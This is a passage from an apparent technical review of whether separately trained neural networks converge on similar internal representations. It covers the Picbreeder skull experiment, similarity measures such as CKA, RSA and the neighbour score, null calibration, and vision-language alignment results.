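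The guarantee is uninformative for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768-dimensional representations, unless ε is below about 0.00065. Even the small CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for it to apply, and it covers only the last layer. Still, when Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths on an artificial task, the wider ones were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

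*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler guarantee, based on the differences between two models' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the logits are close enough, one model's representations are nearly a linear transformation of the other's. The KL divergence limits the distance between logits only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the limit on the squared distance is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor can't be above 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

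The effect also appeared in trained networks. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Students that minimised the KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear classifier could detect in the teacher's last layer. Students that matched the logits kept more of these concepts. This is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 pair that networks with similar predictions can have different representations, although the experiments tested networks trained on artificial data and images, not language models.

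### Two networks that draw the same skull

One vivid case for contingency comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its coordinates. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Researchers call this an open-ended search because users followed whatever interested them and had no fixed target.

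In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used SGD to train the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were effectively identical. Since the only inputs are pixel coordinates, the researchers could also display each neuron's activation over all inputs as a picture.

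In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the network trained by SGD, the neurons formed an irregular patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, but changing individual weights in the SGD network only distorted the picture. The disorder remained when the researchers looked along directions other than single neurons, so rotation alone is unlikely to explain it. Two more Picbreeder images gave similar results.

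Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They attribute this to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later generations could build on that symmetry, whereas SGD was trained on the finished picture from the start. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes produced variations that people found interesting, while gradient descent rewards only performance.

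Large language models differ from these networks in almost every respect. They learn from enormous and varied data, and their architectures reuse weights in ways that might reduce fracture. Kumar and colleagues present the skull as an analogy and look for signs of fracture in the behaviour of larger models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that its arithmetic may have become unified, or may have stayed fractured while covering more cases. Its behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, just as the finished skull doesn't show how a network drew it, so the evidence from large models is suggestive at best.

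Representational optimists, as Kumar and colleagues call them, reply that a single picture gives a network little reason to learn symmetry as a general rule, and that more data might provide one. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover that skulls are symmetrical, but they argue that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where they expect fracture to do the most harm.

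Later experiments suggest that gradient descent is not the whole problem:

- Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network but retrained its other weights by gradient descent, and got partly symmetrical features. Removing near-duplicate neurons from a dense network also helped, but only at certain depths, which differed from picture to picture.
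- Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced a butterfly with much more regular insides. Two of the researchers had worked on the original skull study, which had hinted that open-ended search might be necessary.
- *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by SGD, but its parts didn't correspond neatly to eyes or a mouth, so this version of open-ended search achieved only part of the effect.

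The main limitation of the skull experiment as evidence about universality is that it compared networks trained in very different ways. Strong universality is a claim about networks trained in similar ways, and two networks trained by SGD might be fractured in the same places. The experiment does refute the idea that identical behaviour guarantees identical internal representations. The later experiments are a bigger problem for strong universality, because changing the wiring, depth or training objective was enough to reorganise a network, so the claim may hold only if "trained in similar ways" is defined quite narrowly.

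### Similar structure and what it is about

Even if two models had exactly the same structure, one could still ask whether they represent the same things. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue that similarity scores can't settle the question. They start from what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who takes the horse for a dog hasn't made a mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the person is mistaken.

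The same difficulty arises for networks. Two image models may both group photographs of dogs together because they track dogs, fur, or the gardens where people often photograph dogs. Any of these could produce the same similarities between inputs.

Landau and Keren favour the view that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Older versions of this theory derive function from evolution, which would exclude language models, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning can establish it too. On this view, researchers who want to know what a model represents have to study how its later parts use a state and how that use contributes to success or failure. Braun and colleagues give a formal reason to do so by showing that networks with the same hidden representations can compute different functions.

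This objection is compatible with all the measured similarities, so it counts only against the strong reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which models recover reality itself. It also has less force against evidence from interventions. If strengthening matching directions in two models makes both refuse requests, researchers have learned something about how each model uses its direction, which they couldn't learn from similarity scores alone.

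### The positions compared

| Position | What separately trained models share | What can differ | Does likeness grow with capability? | Source of the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong universality | The same features and circuits, if training is similar | Which neurons carry them | Not part of the claim | Similar tasks and training |
| Platonic convergence | Similarities between inputs, even across kinds of data | Neurons and circuits | Yes | One world behind all data, many tasks, and a bias towards simple solutions |
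| Natural abstractions | High-level concepts | Which of these concepts each model has | Not part of the claim | Compact summaries available in the physical world |
| Weak universality | Principles, or a family of solutions | Which members of the family each network uses | Not part of the claim | The demands of the task |
| "Aristotelian" reading | Which inputs are near neighbours | The overall arrangement | Not for the overall arrangement | Local structure relevant to tasks |
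| *Umwelten* reading | Broad categories | The arrangement within each category | Not for fine detail | Overlap between what different kinds of data record |
| Contingency | Nothing that behaviour alone guarantees | Almost all of the internal organisation | Not by itself | The path and constraints of training |
| Philosophical objection | Similar structure, perhaps without the same content | What the representations are about | Accidental matches may grow too | Similarity scores can't settle it |

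## How the likeness of two representations is measured

These positions disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as the same representation. To compare two models, researchers usually run the same *n* inputs through both and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The tables will differ even if the models have learned the same thing, so a measure of similarity has to ignore some differences and count others. A measure is invariant to a change, such as a rotation of the activation space, if the change never affects the score.

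### Measures that map one model onto the other

The strictest common method matches single neurons by correlation, as Li and colleagues did with their four networks. The result doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or on each neuron's average activation and scale. A high score is good evidence that the networks share individual detectors, but a low score may only mean that they mix the same features differently across neurons.

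Orthogonal Procrustes analysis ignores rotations and reflections of the whole space. It finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimizes ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns the remaining distance into a score by dividing it by ‖*Y*‖ and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the distance between any two inputs is the same in both representations. If the layers have different widths, researchers first have to give them the same number of dimensions, and the definition doesn't specify how.

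Other methods allow any linear map, including stretching and skewing. Linear regression predicts each neuron in one model from a weighted sum of neurons in the other and reports the share of variance explained:

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *YB*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices *B*. The score can depend on the direction of prediction. If *Y* contains everything in *X* and more, *Y* predicts *X* perfectly but *X* doesn't predict *Y*. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the models symmetrically by finding pairs of directions, one in each model, that correlate as strongly as possible.

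Such measures fit the theorem on linear identifiability, which guarantees similarity only up to a linear map. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that they become useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose the comparison uses 1,000 images and a layer of 4,096 neurons. Unless the 1,000 points lie in a subspace of fewer than 1,000 dimensions, a linear map can send them to any positions, so it can turn one representation into an unrelated one without error. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others.

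Kornblith and colleagues also object to ignoring scale. Networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and a measure that ignores stretching gives this agreement no more weight than agreement on directions that hardly vary. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, is an invertible linear change and yet alters how a network behaves. This is a reason to doubt the argument that stretching can be ignored because the next layer could undo it.

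Stitching tests a map between two networks by its effect on behaviour. A researcher trains a simple map from a layer of one network to a layer of another, keeps both networks' weights fixed, and runs the second network's later layers on the mapped activations. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use what the first network computed. The test ignores differences between the representations that the map can undo, and any part of the activations that the later layers don't use. A stitched network can therefore perform well even if the map reproduces the second network's activations poorly.

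### Measures that compare inputs within each model

Researchers can use centred kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) or the mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour score to compare two models without a map between them. They first compare each model's representations of different inputs with one another, and then compare the results between the models.

For CKA, they subtract each neuron's average activation and compute the tables of inner products *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, which have one entry for every pair of inputs. The score is

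CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and changes in overall scale, but not uneven stretching. In tests by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA correctly matched the corresponding layers of networks with different seeds and widths, where earlier measures failed. But the directions with the most variation contribute most to the inner products, so two models can have a high CKA by agreeing on a few such directions while differing on many smaller ones.

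RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with no units in common. They compute the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, often as one minus the correlation between the two lists of activations. They then rank the distances within each model and correlate the ranks:

RSA = ρ(*D*_A, *D*_B)

Here *D*_A and *D*_B are the two lists of *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σδ²/(*N*(*N*² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two models. RSA is unaffected by any change that keeps the distances in the same order, such as one that shrinks large distances more than small ones. A high score therefore shows that the pairs fall in a similar order from closest to farthest in both models, but how much closer some pairs are than others may still differ.

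The mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour score uses only the nearest inputs. If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the sets of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in each model, the score is the average share they have in common:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

A high value shows that the models place the same inputs near each other. It does not measure distances beyond those neighbours or the order of the neighbours within each set.

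| Measure | Differences it ignores | What a perfect score shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Order of neurons; each neuron's average and scale | The same individual neurons |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections | The same distances between all inputs |
| Linear map | Rotation, stretching and skewing | The same information in linear form |
| Stitching | Whatever the map undoes or the later layers don't use | One network's later layers work with the other's activations |
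| CKA | Rotations and overall scale | The same distances, up to one common factor |
| RSA | Any change that keeps the order of distances | The same order of all distances |
| Neighbour score | Everything except which *k* inputs are nearest | The same neighbours for every input |

Shi and colleagues show that if all three measures use the same kind of distance, a perfect CKA score implies a perfect RSA score, which implies a perfect neighbour score, but neither implication holds in reverse. Real scores are almost never perfect, and below 1 the measures can disagree in either direction.

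### Six words in two models

Suppose two models each place six words along a line:

| | cat | dog | rose | tulip | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 23 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 6 | 8 |

Model A puts the flowers close to the animals, perhaps because both are alive, while Model B puts the vehicles close to the animals, perhaps because both move.

With *k* = 1, the neighbour score is 1 because each of the six words has the same nearest word in both models. For example, the nearest word to "cat" is "dog" in both, and the nearest to "rose" is "tulip".

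For RSA there are 15 distances to rank in each model, from 1 for the smallest to 15 for the largest:

| Pairs | Distances in A (ranks) | Distances in B (ranks) | Sum of squared rank differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog, rose–tulip, car–van | 1, 2, 3 (1, 2, 3) | 1, 3, 2 (1, 3, 2) | 2 |
| dog–rose, cat–rose, dog–tulip, cat–tulip | 5, 6, 7, 8 (4, 5, 6, 7) | 19, 20, 22, 23 (12, 13, 14, 15) | 256 |
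| dog–car, cat–car, dog–van, cat–van | 19, 20, 22, 23 (12, 13, 14, 15) | 5, 6, 7, 8 (4, 5, 6, 7) | 256 |
| tulip–car, rose–car, tulip–van, rose–van | 12, 14, 15, 17 (8, 9, 10, 11) | 17, 14, 15, 12 (11, 9, 10, 8) | 18 |

The squared differences add up to 532, so RSA = 1 − 6 × 532 / (15 × 224) = 0.05. CKA is also low, at about 0.01. In one dimension, it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions.

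The models agree perfectly by the neighbour score but are almost unrelated by RSA. Both results are correct, because the models contain the same pairs but arrange them differently. The neighbour score also depends on *k*. With *k* = 2, only one of each word's two nearest neighbours is the same in both models, so the score falls to 0.5, compared with an average of 0.4 for two unrelated models.

Two representations can score high on representational similarity analysis (RSA) even when their nearest neighbours differ. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) simulated 20 points in five classes. When two models had the same class centres but the points within each class were shuffled, RSA was 0.93, while a version of RSA restricted to nearest neighbours gave −0.16. A rise in one score therefore does not show that representations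 are converging in every respect, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also warns.

### How width raises the score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated models would get. Gröger and colleagues found that for CKA this chance level rises with layer width.

Suppose each model has *d* neurons, all unrelated to the other model's neurons. In a sample of *n* inputs, two unrelated neurons will still correlate slightly by chance, and the square of this correlation averages 1/(*n* − 1). If all neurons have the same variance, the numerator of CKA amounts to the sum of *d*² such squares, or about *d*²/(*n* − 1). When *d* is much smaller than *n*, the denominator grows in proportion to *d*. CKA's chance level is therefore roughly *d*/*n*, or about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs. When Gröger and colleagues compared tables of unrelated random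 numbers, CKA approached 0.8 in the widest settings, while RSA and the neighbour score stayed below 0.1.

Real neurons are correlated, so the number of neurons overstates how much similarity arises by chance. Shi and colleagues give the chance level, the exact average over random pairings of the inputs, as √(*P*_A*P*_B)/(*n* − 1), where *P* is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a layer's activations use. If two layers of 4,096 neurons each use about 50 dimensions, their chance level on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05. If they each use 500, it is about 0.49.

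Width also inflates the measured similarity of models that really are somewhat alike. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for two simple random models that share part of their signal, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models become wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true value is, say, 0.25. With enough dimensions, all inputs end up about equally far apart in both models, so the two tables look alike.

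The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one model has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among the input's *k* neighbours in the other. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the average score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. A neighbour score of 0.1 is about ten times that, while a CKA of 0.1 could be due to chance.

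The neighbour score depends on the size of the collection. The ten nearest inputs are the closest 4% of a collection of 256, but only the closest 0.06% of a collection of 16,384, so a larger collection makes the test finer. Shi and colleagues found that typical scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by at most 4% when *k*/*n* was the same. For *k* = 1 the difference was as large as 19%.

### How depth raises the score

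Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two models with 32 layers each, that means 1,024 comparisons. Some pairs score higher than others by chance, and reporting the highest score favors those pairs.

Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs and σ describes how much the scores vary by chance. This limit grows slowly, rising by about 10% when *M* goes from 1,024 to 4,096. Yet when they built artificial models from unrelated random layers, the highest CKA was still greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the two distortions together can make models seem to converge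 as they grow.

### Null calibration

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores that the same two models get when the pairing of inputs is random. The procedure has four steps, shown here with invented scores:

1. Compute the similarity as usual. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.60 on 1,024 inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the first model's activations for a cat might be paired with the second model's activations for a bridge, and compute CKA again. Each model keeps its own arrangement of the inputs, but any real correspondence between the models is gone.
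3. Repeat this until there are 200 shuffled scores, add the original score, and sort all 201. At a significance level of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st score from the bottom. Suppose it is 0.50.
4. Rescale the original score *s* as max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0). Here this gives (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1. Suppose a wider model has a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. Its calibrated score is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, so the wider model, which looked more similar before calibration, now looks less similar. Calibration changes neighbour scores much less. With a threshold of 0.012, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.15.

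If the reported score is the highest across layers, the calibration has to include the search for that maximum. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer, then recompute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest. They set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation that comes from picking the highest of many scores.

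Gröger and colleagues' calibrated scores closely matched those from an existing correction that works only for CKA. For image and text models, calibration removed most of the rise in CKA with model size but not the rise in the neighbour score. They base their "Aristotelian" reading on this result.

### What calibration can't correct

Shi and colleagues found that when a maximum over layers is calibrated, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair has the highest observed score. If this chance level grows faster than the observed maximum, calibration can reverse a trend. For three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, compared with vision models, calibration changed the average rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85.

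Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a collection contains ten frames from each of 100 videos, for example, it has far fewer independent inputs than frames. Researchers then have to restrict the shuffling to preserve the grouping by video.

A more basic limitation is that two models given the same inputs can score above the random-pairing baseline without having learned anything similar. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared speech models with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can measure directly from recordings. The median RSA across fifteen languages was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, but untrained networks with random weights reached 0.50. An untrained network preserves some of the structure of its input, and random pairing doesn't separate this from what training adds.

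Calibration cannot make up for a poor choice of inputs either. Two models may agree on how cats differ from cars but disagree on how one breed of dog differs from another, so the score depends on which of these distinctions the inputs include. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the size of this effect. In their study, trained models captured the arrangement of vowels better than simple acoustic features did, by a gap of 0.0545. Choosing different vowel categories without changing their number moved the gap by 0.146 on average, whereas changing the number from five to 28 moved it by only 0.005. No choice of similarity measure removes this dependence, because researchers choose the inputs before they compute any distances.

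### Geometry and function

All these measures except stitching describe how activations are arranged. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work showing that many of them amount to comparing the best linear readouts of two representations, meaning what a linear classifier could extract from each. But a network's later layers may not use everything that such a classifier could extract.

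Representations with similar geometry can therefore differ in function, and vice versa. Khaous and Wisniewski cite experiments that drove CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computed, and others in which some measures missed changes that did affect the computation. This makes a low CKA ambiguous. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), for example, small networks for recognising handwritten digits reached matching accuracy, but differences in CKA due to their training histories persisted through 50,000 updates. The networks may have solved the task differently, or the differences may not have mattered to their later layers.

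One way to choose between measures is to compare their results with the networks' behaviour. The ReSi benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets, with ten training seeds for each architecture. Some of its tests check whether pairs of networks that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in their accuracy or predictions. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test new measures, notes that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task, so no single measure is best.

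Functional tests measure likeness more directly, by moving something from one model to another and observing the effect. Stitching moves a whole layer's activations. A narrower test moves a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. For example, a researcher might map one model's refusal direction into a second model's activation space, add it to that model's activations, and see whether the second model starts refusing too.

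These tests also need controls. A flexible map trained on the task may learn to solve part of it, so researchers keep the map simple and check how well it does with activations from an untrained network. For a steering vector, they can compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Failure is less informative than success, because the models may lack a common feature or the map may be poor.

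## Higher layers of vision networks, and vision models compared with language models

Some of the earliest evidence about the higher layers of image networks came from stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), as summarised by Huh and colleagues, joined an image classifier trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of scenes. The combined network still performed well, but early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

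This result fits that of Li and colleagues from the same year, who found far fewer matching neurons in the higher layers, but it doesn't settle whether higher layers differ when the task is the same. A scene classifier has to tell kitchens from restaurants, and an ImageNet classifier has to tell breeds of dog apart, so their last layers probably differ even though both need to detect edges in their first. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare training objectives, and found that networks trained without labels align closely with their counterparts trained with labels.

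### Shared concepts and shared circuits

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found individual neurons that respond to the same visual concepts in models with different architectures, tasks and training data. Huh and colleagues describe these neurons as a common dictionary that all the models discovered independently. But a search for shared neurons finds only those that match, so most neurons in a layer could still lack a counterpart, as Li and colleagues found in higher layers.

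Different models may also share features that are directions in activation space and don't match individual neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single sparse autoencoder that takes in activations from several vision models and reconstructs one model's activations from another's. The concepts the models share range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects, so the overlap extends well beyond early vision.

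In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the comparison from features to circuits. They built on the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. This produces a substitute network whose features and connections researchers can trace from input to output.

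The team trained substitutes of this kind on pairs of large vision models, using one set of features for both models in a pair. For each class of image, such as rabbits, they pruned each model's features down to a circuit and then identified the features that both circuits kept. There were typically a few hundred of these per pair, and they alone produced 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features in the shared set survived in only one model's circuit. The team also transferred a class from one model to another without any training steps in the second model.

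This is the most direct evidence so far that large vision models share computations over many layers. It also fits weak universality better than strong universality, because the two models share many features that only one of them needs for a given class.

The percentages are harder to interpret because they are relative to the substitute circuit, and such circuits can reproduce a model's outputs while skipping steps the model takes. Training one set of features for two models may also favour features that work for both. It would help to know how much accuracy the same number of randomly chosen features retains, and what happens when one of the two models is untrained. The paper's abstract reports neither. These objections apply less to the transfer of a class, since it changed what the second model could do.

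Similarity scores allow broader but less detailed comparisons. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved in a standard set of visual tests, then used photographs of scenes to compute neighbour scores within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

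Even good vision models don't agree completely. Koepke and colleagues measured an RSA of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Unrelated models would probably score lower than 0.82, since DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2 and uses a similar training method. These figures indicate how much agreement to expect between two models that both process images.

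### Comparing pictures with captions

A vision model and a language model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and treated each image and its caption as one item. The neighbour score then measures whether the images nearest to a given image belong to the same items as the captions nearest to its caption. They used *k* = 10 and reported the best-scoring pair of layers for each pair of models.

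The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also matched language models more closely. Language models that more closely matched the vision model DINOv2 scored higher on a test of common sense and a test of school mathematics, though mathematics scores rose only above a certain level of similarity.

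CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions, had the highest scores, but these fell after further training on ImageNet classification. Some of CLIP's agreement with language models therefore came from having seen text, and training for a narrower visual task removed part of that agreement. The other vision models had learned from images alone, so their agreement with language models is more interesting.

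At the highest scores, about 0.16, an image and its caption had on average between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 of a neighbour for unrelated models. This agreement is far above chance but far from complete, and the main evidence for convergence is the upward trend.

### Whether the trend survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and calibrated every score against shuffled pairings. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

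They also tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together. After calibration, it showed no alignment. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The team's "Aristotelian" hypothesis therefore covers only neighbourhood relationships, not local distances.

The result for CKA is less conclusive than it looks. Shi and colleagues reran the analysis on four families of language models, correlating CKA with model size within each family and averaging over the vision models:

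| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend in CKA before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished or reversed in the families whose chance level grew at least as fast as their raw CKA, and it remained in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or the last layers, instead of searching all pairs of layers for the highest score, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, although their own evidence for it is also limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contribute only three model sizes, too few for a statistically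 significant trend.

Another of their results also casts some doubt on the neighbour score. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activations before comparing models. With this step, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score, after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each list of activations to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This is plausibly because a few neurons in the larger models have such extreme activations that they dominate the distances. If so, cutting off those activations is sensible. The result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that the upward trend can depend on a processing step that few discussions of the hypothesis mention.

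### What happens in a larger collection

Among 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbour is often not very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues kept the original items as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, one of a million items from Wikipedia and another of 15 million from the web. With a million items instead of 1,024, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 to 0.906 for images in DINOv2, and from 0.502 to 0.757 for captions in OpenLLaMA. Although these neighbours were closer, they usually differed between the two models.

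With *k* = 10, the neighbour score of these two models fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. On average, an image and its caption shared more than one of their ten neighbours in the smaller set, but only about one neighbour per twelve image-caption pairs in the larger set. With *k* = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

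The smaller score is partly expected, since finding the same ten items among 15 million is a much harder test. Agreement actually rose relative to chance, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score near 1% can't indicate convergence, however far above chance it is.

The better argument comes from a control. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the test is not too hard for two models to pass.

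Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a collection of everyday photographs with captions, which they enlarged from 256 items to 16,384. With *k* = 10, the median score for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling of the collection. The score fell by about 14% per doubling for pairs of vision models, and by about 1% for pairs of Pythia models with different seeds. For unrelated models, it would halve with each doubling. Agreement between vision models therefore also declines as the test becomes finer, but much more slowly than agreement between a vision model and a language model.

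When Koepke and colleagues set *k* to 1% of the items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. This meant using 10 neighbours out of about a thousand items, but 150,000 out of 15 million. Among a million items, the trend with language ability was absent with *k* = 10 but reappeared when *k* was 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues also used a dataset with several generated captions for each image and several generated images for each caption. Adding more of either lowered the neighbour score, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. This result reflects the measure more than the models. Suppose a collection contains twelve pictures of the same red bicycle and one caption for them. The nearest neighbours of each picture are the other eleven, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be about something else. The models may therefore get a low score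 even if they disagree very little. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they adjusted *k* for each item to its local density and treated all captions of an image as one item, the score stayed stable.

### Is one per cent of the collection "local"?

Gröger and colleagues call agreement on ten neighbours out of 1,024 "local", while Koepke and colleagues call it "coarse". Both descriptions are reasonable. The ten nearest neighbours are local compared with CKA, which uses the distances between all pairs of items, but coarse because they are the nearest 1% of a small and varied collection. If only ten of the 1,024 images show birds, a model can find most of a sparrow's neighbours by recognising birds, without distinguishing a sparrow from a finch. A collection of 15 million images with the same proportion of birds would contain nearly 150,000 of them, and the ten nearest neighbours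 would depend on much finer differences.

For images and text, the results from larger collections rule out one reading of "convergence to shared local neighbourhoods", namely that models agree on fine detail and disagree only about the large-scale arrangement. The calibrated neighbour trend is evidence that better language models agree more with vision models about roughly which things belong together.

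*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026, raises another objection to the word "local". The neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways. The neighbour score covers small neighbourhoods and uses only which items are related, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on how far apart the items are. If the neighbour score keeps its trend and CKA loses it, either difference could be the cause.

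To separate them, the study used a measure of the whole collection that ignores distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest possible total length. A tree on *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, even after calibration. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

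The study then added distances to both measures. It gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / τ)

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

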